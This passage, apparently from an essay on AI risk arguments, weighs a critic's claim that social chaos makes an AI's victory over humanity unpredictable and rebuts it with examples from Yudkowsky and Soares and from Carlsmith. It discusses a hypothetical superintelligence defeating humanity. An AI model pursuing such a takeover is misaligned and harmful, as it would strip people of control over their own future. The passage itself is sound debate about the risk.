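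Internet of Bugs tries to settle part of this by theory. The essay argues that no AI could predict how billions of people would respond to an attack, because human society is chaotic and tiny differences can grow into enormous ones, as they do in the weather. It concludes that the belief that an AI would inevitably win is a matter of faith. This argument implies that the danger claim is false, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that nothing could count against it. It does give a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be certain to win. But people can often predict a result without predicting the details, as Yudkowsky and Soares's melting ice cube illustrates, and an army can defeat a weaker one without knowing what each enemy soldier will do. The argument also has little force against someone like Carlsmith, who never thought that an AI would be certain to win.
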